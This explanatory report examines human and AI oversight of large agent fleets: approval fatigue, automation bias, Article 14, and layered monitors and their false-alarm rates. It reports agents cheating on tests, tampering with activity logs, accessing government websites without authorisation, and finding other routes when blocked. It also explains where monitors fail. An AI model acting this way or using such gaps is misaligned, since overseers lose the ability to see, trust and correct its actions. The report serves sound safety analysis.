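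There is no single correct number of agents for one person to manage. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* proposes a "span of complexity" that depends on how many agents are running, how autonomous they are and how closely they are linked. One person might manage a thousand agents that label photographs but only two that negotiate contracts with each other.

A large organisation can work despite a limited span of control, because supervisors can have supervisors of their own. If each person oversees ten subordinates, 25 million agents require eight layers and about 2.8 million supervisors. With a span of 1,000, they require three layers and about 25,000 supervisors.

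Each layer of oversight passes on only a summary of what it knows, so the people at the top lack full oversight even if everyone below them is competent. Their oversight is adequate only if the summaries include what matters. *The CASE Framework* suggests relying less on summaries by letting each team oversee its own agents within company-wide limits. This works better for faults within one team's fleet than for harm that several fleets cause together.

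### Firms, markets and power grids

People rely every day on systems that no one fully oversees. Adomaitis points out that an experienced project manager cannot know everything that happens in a complex project but can often tell when it is going wrong. No official examines every trade on a stock exchange as it happens, and no engineer watches every line in a power grid. If full oversight were necessary for safety, none of these systems would be acceptable.

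Power grids and stock markets depend heavily on controls that work without anyone watching. Protective relays can disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading a major stock-index future helped to stop the future's fall, and people worked out the causes later. These systems also fail badly at times. In August 2003, faulty alarm software left grid operators in Ohio unaware that power lines were failing, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

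The comparison with firms and power grids is a strong reply to the claim that only full oversight is adequate, but it doesn't show that a fleet of agents is as safe as a firm. Employees can lose their jobs or go to prison for misconduct, and some refuse improper orders or report them. They also differ from one another, so one dishonest accountant doesn't make the whole department dishonest. Copies of a single model tend to share faults, and an update can give all of them a new one at once. Engineers have had more than a century to learn how power grids fail, but a new AI model may behave differently from one released a few months earlier.

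### Whether full oversight is the right standard

Ashby wrote that when a system grows too large to observe completely, the observer should aim for partial knowledge that is sufficient for the practical purpose. An engineer, for example, can design a bridge without considering every atom in its girders. Adomaitis applies similar reasoning to agents and asks for signals that are good enough to act on.

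*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough variety to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. On this account, people can lose control of the details while keeping control of what they care about. During the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's staff didn't follow the mathematics, but they kept control of the project by choosing the problems, moving agents between them and arranging for useful ideas to pass from one group to another.

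In the July incident, OpenAI lost control at the higher level too, because a test does not measure what it is supposed to when agents cheat on it. Chin and colleagues also warn that people can lose control through AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence, an AI that would surpass people in almost everything.

Even partial oversight has requirements. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer must be able to see what is happening independently of what the agent reports. An employee who approves payments using only the agent's own summaries, with 20 seconds for each, does not meet most of these requirements.

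### A few large sites or many small ones

Concentrating agents in large data centres could make some kinds of oversight easier. Inspectors could visit five giant sites more easily than thousands of server rooms. A large operator can also afford specialists and keep all its records in one format. The biggest sites are visible from space, whereas a one-megawatt installation may look like any other building. Splitting a big site into small ones would not reduce the total amount of text that overseers have to read.

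The case for large sites is weaker on the consequences of failure, because a stolen administrator's password might expose far more computing power at a huge site than at a small one. Large sites are easier to find and inspect, but that does not make it easier to understand what the agents in them are doing. Putting fleets in the same building also does not give anyone the right to compare their transcripts.

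### Ordinary management

The journalist Timothy Lee argued in 2025 that organisations already know how to supervise workers they cannot fully trust. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he describes testing a coding agent that kept asking for permission to run commands. He often did not understand the requests and soon gave blanket approval for many of them. He thinks approving each step is the wrong method. A company can instead give each agent only the files it needs, run it in an isolated environment and review the finished work before using it. This may be easier with agents than with employees, since the company can start a separate copy for each task and delete it afterwards.

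Lee expects that important decisions will still start with a written proposal, which others review before anyone carries it out. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months or years, so a week of review would add little delay. He doubts that competition will force banks or hospitals to give up such reviews, because serious mistakes can bring lawsuits and ruin reputations.

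Readers of Understanding AI objected that a sufficiently capable agent might escape its isolated environment or persuade people to approve a bad plan. They also objected that reviewers might defer to an AI that everyone calls superhuman, and that in combat, a side that waits for human approval might lose. Lee accepted that combat was one of the harder cases, but he expected people to keep making strategic decisions, such as where to send drones, while machines made the tactical ones. He also argued that institutions learn from mistakes, as the legal profession learned to check AI-written briefs after some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing them unchecked.

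The July incident strengthens the objection about isolation, on which much of Lee's case depends. His argument about slow physical projects also applies poorly to entirely digital work, such as moving money or changing software already in use. It remains persuasive for factories, clinical trials and other projects in which review takes little time compared with the work. Learning from mistakes is a good method only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from.

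### From watching to bounding

Lee disagrees with the pessimists about how dangerous agents are, but his main remedy is close to the sixth step of their argument. He would restrict what an agent can reach so that nobody has to watch it constantly. They disagree largely about whether such restrictions will contain more capable agents.

The sixth step is too broad as a general rule. An agent that drafts birthday messages needs no special limits on its wording if its user reads each message before sending it. Some mistakes, such as misfiling a document, can be easier to fix than to prevent. Limits set in advance are most useful for actions that are harmful, hard to reverse and too fast or numerous for people to check.

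The weak conclusion, that the people in charge of a large, busy site will miss some consequential actions, is hard to dispute. The strong conclusion requires evidence that they could not keep the harm tolerable even with delays, automatic checks and limits. Such a failure is more plausible with millions of agents trading with one another than with agents proving theorems on isolated computers.

Limits can also fail, because whoever sets them has to foresee what could go wrong. A company might require human approval for any payment above $10,000. If 100 of its agents each pay $9,000 to the same fraudster, the company loses $900,000 without any agent breaking the rule. To prevent this, the company needs a limit on its agents' combined payments and a system that adds them up before the money leaves.

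## What human overseers catch and miss

Many limits on agents rely on people to decide the exceptions. For example, a rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to a person protects a company only if that person notices the fraudulent ones. Several studies from 2026 measure how well people make such decisions. Most of them cover software developers supervising a few coding agents, so they are only indirect evidence about people supervising a large fleet.

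### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* if an agent must wait for their approval before acting, and *on the loop* if the agent acts by itself while they watch and may step in.

An approver has to understand what each requested action would do, judge whether it serves the task, and be free to refuse. A watcher has to keep paying attention while nothing goes wrong, recognise when something does, and stop the agent before the action takes effect. An agent that needs approval stops if its approver falls asleep, whereas a watched agent carries on unsupervised.

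In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi trace the idea of a human in the loop to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents accidents. With autonomous weapons, the person authorises the use of force. In machine learning, the person's responses help train the model. Someone who uses a coding agent may do all three jobs at once while trying to finish their own work.

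### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
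- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every step, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and step in when needed. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

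Article 14 does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices (Council of the EU, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

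The EU AI Act classes agents as high-risk based on what they are used for, not the size of the data centre they run in. Article 14 would probably cover a fleet that screens job applicants but not one that repairs websites, even if both used the same model.

### Automation bias

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable, but when it failed to announce an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people working without it. Some also followed its wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

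Both errors can occur with agents. Someone on the loop may overlook a fault because no alarm has sounded, and someone in the loop may approve a bad action because the agent proposed it. Programmers can also misjudge their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to think their code was secure.

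Article 14 relies partly on awareness of the problem, which may not help much. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness probably didn't cause the carelessness, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but it didn't make these developers careful either.

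### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

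If nearly every request is safe, even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant a request that they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

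Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of this, because even fresh testers missed about five commands in six.

The automated check that Anthropic was testing blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, raising the share blocked by about half a percentage point over the automated check alone.

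Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the study may understate how much people catch. The testers had nothing to lose in the artificial environment, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers were professionals who knew that someone was judging their work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

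If one reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, adding a second with the same catch rate would raise the total to only about 25 per cent, assuming the two make their mistakes independently. Reaching 95 per cent would take 21 such reviewers. In practice it would take even more, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own settings, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

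People also approve bad requests because the requests contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything in the script.

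According to *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies them permission, so a reviewer who refuses a harmful request may have to recognise the same harm again in a different form. The software practitioners in the study said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

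Many users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks off, and that 62 per cent of users had at some point either turned the checks off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. These users no longer approve the affected actions in advance, so their oversight depends on how closely they watch.

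### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so watching may have seemed unnecessary. When they noticed an agent going astray, they found it difficult to correct. One developer had to stop an agent and start again because it did not get back on track even when given the right information.

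The developers also found the finished code hard to review, partly because they had not written it. One spent quite a while working out how to change even a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, it might also alter other parts of the program, so the developers had to review everything again.

To save time, the developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed instead of reading closely, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", so a rule that people must read everything would not have helped.

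Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some are sensible, since good tests may find more mistakes than a tired reader. But tests of the finished code do not show whether the agent copied a password or deleted a file while writing it.

Wu and colleagues found the same gap in their survey. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figure may not hold for developers in general. The researchers also had to discard most of the 583 responses they received, including one that appeared to have been written by a chatbot.

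People intervene more when judging whether the agent is doing what they want. The developers in the survey stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they have spotted a danger. But a plan is short, comes before the work and concerns the user's own goal, which they understand.

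People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

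The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users pay some attention, but it is weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was that an action looked dangerous.

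Human involvement was also lower for harder work. On Anthropic's service for developers, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's AI model made these classifications, and it could not see any later reviews by customers.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

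The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an older form of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate an industrial process and leave a human operator to take over when the automation fails. But an operator who seldom runs the process loses practice and no longer knows exactly what state it is in. The more reliable the automation, the less experience the operator has when it fails, and the remaining failures are likely to be unusual.

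Some evidence of such skill loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may account for part of the drop.

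No comparable measurement exists for people who supervise agents. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it hard to understand code they had not written, but this does not show that they had become worse programmers, because a colleague's code is also hard to understand.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill needed to do it well. Their position paper presents no new data, and the steps in its argument rest on different kinds of evidence.

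| Step of the argument | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests make people less attentive | Approval records, the experiment with planted commands, interviews | Studies of doctors who receive repeated computer alerts |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | Interviews with developers | Decades of research on automation |
| People lose the skills they need to judge the work | Almost none | Research on older automation, and on people who write or think with the help of chatbots |
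| Careless approvals train agents to win approval | None | Studies in which people prefer chatbots that agree with them |

The last step is a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it is fluent and confident. The model's developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training. The next version then produces more plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good, and reviewers find even less to question. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer treats approval as a measure of quality. The developer could weaken the effect by comparing approvals with an independent check.

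The claim also treats fatigue and loss of skill as one problem. Fatigue builds up within hours and may pass after a rest, but a lost skill may take months of practice to recover. Most of the evidence on skill concerns people who let a machine do their work. Someone who spends all day looking for mistakes in agents' code might lose the ability to write programs but get better at finding mistakes.

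One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Anthropic's usage data partly support both sides, since experienced users interrupt their agents more often but also approve more actions without looking.

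Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. Even a well-behaved agent can misunderstand an unclear instruction, so users would still have some mistakes to catch.

### Oversight saturation

Individual reviewers can tire and lose skill, but a whole organisation can also reach oversight saturation, the point at which agents outpace their overseers. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, reviewers then begin to trust the agents too readily, approve requests by reflex, and disengage. Eventually they may no longer know enough to do the job.

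Managers may not notice when reviewers have too many requests to judge properly. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to judge a request properly, or 30 requests an hour. If 60 arrive each hour and the reviewer keeps to two minutes each, the queue will grow by 30 an hour. If the reviewer spends only one minute on each, there will be no queue and the process will look efficient, even though no request is getting a proper review.

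The Gradient Institute therefore recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer, based on how risky the decisions are. The organisation should record how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agents. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This limits the fleet to what its reviewers can handle, so a company that needs its agents to work quickly may be tempted to raise the maximum instead.

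### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some remedies make approval harder. Reviewers might have to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or explain which assumption their approval depends on. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this kind of friction in 2021 with 199 people, who made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they received it with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that sells agents has a reason to leave friction out. The experiment also involved single decisions, so it did not test whether the benefit would last through hundreds of requests a day.

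Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. The experiment with planted commands suggests that these would have limited value on their own, because even if a break restored the testers completely, they would catch only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve skills over the longer term, and the Gradient Institute similarly advises organisations to reserve some decisions for people. Neither rotation nor practice without AI has been tested on people who supervise agents.

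Changing who does the reviewing may help more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an overseer who does not benefit when the agent's work goes ahead. Developers who supervise their own coding agents do not meet this condition, because every refusal delays their work. A separate reviewer does not have this incentive to approve, but knows less about what the developer wanted.

An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting known errors among the real requests. The Gradient Institute suggests giving reviewers the same cases once with plenty of time and once under their normal workload, to measure how much the workload impairs their reviewing. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of bad requests has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 planted ones and will typically catch two or three, while a reviewer who catches 90 per cent will catch about 18. Twenty planted errors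 are enough to tell a poor reviewer from a good one, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

The remaining remedy is to ask people for fewer, better-chosen decisions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic advises governments not to require approval for every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells such agents, but its advice agrees with the evidence on approval fatigue. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses an automated classifier to decide which actions need attention, and reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. This shows that software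 can ask people less often, but not that it picks the right requests or that people judge them more carefully.

Even if people review only irreversible actions, a large site may produce too many for them to judge. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the tool calls on its service for developers are irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, with 38 calls per run, the agents calculated for Stargate Abilene would make about 1.1 billion irreversible calls a day. Judging them at ten minutes each would take about 23 million people working eight-hour days. For a few thousand people to judge the rest, software would have to settle more than 99.9 per cent of these calls.

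## Using AI systems to monitor other AI systems

The software that decides on most of these actions can itself be an AI model. In delegated monitoring, AI systems read the transcripts or planned actions of other AI systems and pass the suspicious ones to people. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical. The institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government. A model reads text much faster than it writes it, so one monitor can keep up with several agents.

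### From the log to the reviewer

Monitoring starts with a log of what each agent did, when, with which tools and on whose behalf. Microsoft advises companies to record the identity behind each request, and notes that many want basic information such as how many agents they have. The agents must not be able to edit the log. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that about one in five of the agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face had tried to tamper with their activity records.

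A cheap check then covers everything in the log, a more expensive check covers whatever the first one flags, and people judge what remains. Auto mode in Claude Code, the automated check that Anthropic compared with human testers, works in this way, except that it examines actions before they happen:

1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through, such as reading a file. Edits inside the user's project also pass, because the user can review them later.
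2. A Claude model examines every other action and answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is "block", the model examines the same material again, and this time it reasons in writing before it decides.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

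Anthropic tested the two model stages on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second check raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The second check looks only at what the first flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot find anything the first check missed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

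In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program, for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. This may be why auto mode did better in the experiment with planted commands, which were clearly dangerous whatever the user had said before. It missed 11 per cent of them.

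A monitor can also examine a whole run instead of one action at a time. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a two-stage monitor of this kind that the data company uses internally. In one example, an agent investigating a service outage goes beyond the approved diagnostics and tries to break into another system. Examining the whole run makes this change of purpose easier to detect, but a monitor that waits for the run to end will detect it too late to stop the agent.

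### What monitoring costs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much money a cheap first check can save. They screen conversations with Claude for harmful content, especially help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the extra computation required by the first version of the system as moderate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later put it at 23.7 per cent, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new version, acknowledges that this limited the system's practical use. The new version adds only about 1 per cent. It begins with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally as it processes text.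 Because Claude already produces these numbers, the probe can screen every conversation with very little extra computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and Claude's replies.

If the first check adds a fraction *c*<sub>1</sub> to the computing cost, the second would add *c*<sub>2</sub> if it ran on everything, and the first passes on a share *q* of the traffic, then the total overhead is about

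*c*<sub>1</sub> + *q* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

A check that would add 23.7 per cent to the computing load if it ran on every exchange adds only about 1 per cent if it runs on one exchange in 25. At a site with 400,000 GPUs, checking every exchange would occupy about 77,000 of them, and checking one in 25 would occupy about 4,000.

The new version also refuses fewer harmless requests. It refused 0.05 per cent of them during a month of real use, whereas the old version raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

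But neither version looks for misbehaving agents. They would not flag an agent that deleted a customer's database, so the 1 per cent figure is not an estimate for monitoring a fleet. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful in almost any conversation, but a user may have asked for a database to be deleted, and a monitor has to read more of the transcript to find out. A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't add a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. It can pay for a second model to read the text, but this costs more. Anthropic earlier estimated that using its small Claude 3.5 Haiku model to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise running costs by about 25 per cent.

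Searching the records after something has gone wrong is expensive too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to Australian and American government websites, among others, and warned more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. According to The Indian Express, the company was using AI to search 50 petabytes of data for further cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

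### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose a fleet completes 25 million runs a day and 250 of them are bad. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises

250 × 0.95 ≈ 238 real alerts and

24,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 25,000 false ones.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts are real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 4,200 hours, or a day's work for 526 reviewers. The monitor still misses 12 or 13 bad runs a day.

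The monitor is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless runs, but there are 100,000 times as many harmless runs as bad ones. In general, if a share *b* of runs is bad, the monitor catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of alerts that are real is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half the alerts to be real, *f* must be about equal to *bc*, which here is one false alarm in about 105,000 harmless runs.

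| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 250,000 | 0.1 per cent | 5,200 |
| 0.1 per cent | 25,000 | 0.9 per cent | 526 |
| 0.01 per cent | 2,700 | 9 per cent | 57 |
| 0.001 per cent | 490 | 49 per cent | 10 |

The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. Raising the catch rate from 95 to 99 per cent would add only ten alerts a day. But making a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually lowers its catch rate, as happened with Anthropic's second check.

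The monitor helps a great deal, even with about 105 false alarms for every real one. If the same reviewers read 25,000 random runs a day, they would find about one bad run every four days, instead of 238 a day. But 25 million runs is less than 1 per cent of what the calculated number of agents at Stargate Abilene could complete in a day. At the same error rates, the whole site would need about 76,000 reviewers.

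Anthropic's figure of 0.4 per cent is for single actions, and a run contains many. If it applied independently to each of 38 actions, the monitor would wrongly block something in about 14 per cent of harmless runs. That would be 3.5 million runs a day in this fleet, far too many for people to review. Auto mode avoids this by sending the block to the agent, so a false alarm usually means one more attempt by the agent instead of ten minutes of someone's time. Gusto, a payroll software company, found at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, according to Anthropic. Sending blocks to the agent works when it can find a safe alternative, but is less useful for learning about the agents, because nobody examines most of the blocks.

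A sensible warning sign can also produce too many alerts. One of the sites OpenAI's agents entered belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was collecting public spending data, and when the site denied it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitor should have treated this as a red flag. But agents often try a second way when the first fails, and are instructed to look for one in auto mode. Flagging every second attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. Auto mode's limits of three and 20 blocks are a compromise, because a person is called in only when an agent is blocked repeatedly.

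Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially when nearly everything they see is harmless. If they recognise 80 per cent of the real alerts, they and the monitor together catch only 76 per cent of the bad runs, and 60 of the 250 get through.

### Monitoring in tiers

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that companies should monitor each agent according to its risk. At present, they write, companies decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. They consider the matter urgent because agents increasingly act instead of only looking things up. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that can take actions such as editing files or making payments rose from 27 to 65 per cent.

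Tiers can considerably reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose that one million of the 25 million daily runs can do serious harm, and that these include 200 of the 250 bad ones. If the company sends reviewers only the alerts from this group, they receive about 1,190 a day, of which 16 per cent are real. The company then needs 25 reviewers instead of 526, but it misses 60 bad runs a day instead of 12 or 13. This trade-off is worthwhile if the 50 bad runs in the lower tier only produce bad summaries of meetings, but not if the company has misjudged what those agents can do.

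Srikumar and Nguyen cite the fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers as a precedent, but that precedent is for a slightly different method. Anthropic's probe screens all traffic and uses the content to select what gets a closer look. In a tiered system, someone decides in advance which agents get that closer look, and a mistake in that decision affects every run. The two methods can be combined by running a cheap check on all agents and setting a lower threshold for closer review of the dangerous ones.

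A company sorting its agents has to consider how freely they work as well as what they can access. Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues, writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, distinguish constrained agents, which follow predefined workflows with predefined tools, from unconstrained ones, which choose and combine tools themselves and remember earlier sessions. The company also has to review its sorting regularly. Arora warns that agents gradually gain access to more tools and systems, until they do far more than anyone originally approved.

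Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format for logs, which would record at least the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. A bank's agent might use one company's model and another's software while running on a third company's computers, so parts of the record are held by firms that do not share them. With a common format, one monitor could read all the logs if the firms shared them, though the format would not oblige them to. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already provides part of this format, with conventions for logging model calls and tool calls.

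One objection is cost. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves consider it impractical for a bank to store and process every reasoning step and tool call. For text, processing probably costs more than storage. If each of the 25 million runs contains 49,000 tokens, as in Artificial Analysis' sample, and a token takes up about four bytes, a day's transcripts come to about 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A monitor that read them all once would process 1.2 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as the agents wrote. A company could therefore keep detailed records of every run and have a model read only some of them closely.

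Keeping everything makes the other objection, privacy, more serious. The log of an agent that checks loan applications contains the applicants' credit histories. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST that draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts, describes a trade-off between privacy and detail. It also notes that the law or a promise to customers may prevent companies from sharing logs. Srikumar and Nguyen propose deciding what the log contains, who may read it and how long the company keeps it at the time the format is designed. This limits the damage from a leak, but a monitor still can't find evidence that the log leaves out.

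The experts at the workshops also complained that monitoring had no trusted standards, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after an alert. They were describing their own experience in 2025, so the report does not show how common these problems are. In a letter published on 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders promised draft voluntary standards that would cover monitoring, according to Inc. Russia.

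Some companies have not decided who should do the monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, 38 per cent of whom said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI. The survey came from Cisco, whose Splunk business sells monitoring software.

### Whether constraints should replace monitoring

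Some critics think companies should isolate and limit their agents instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such constraints matter, but reply that constraints only work against failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the others.

The reply is only partly right, because monitors also depend on prediction. Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, and someone had to think of them. Arora similarly says that a monitor can be only as good as the boundary it checks against. An AI monitor has some advantage over a fixed rule, since it can apply a general description, such as "sending internal data outside the company", to a case that its designers did not foresee.

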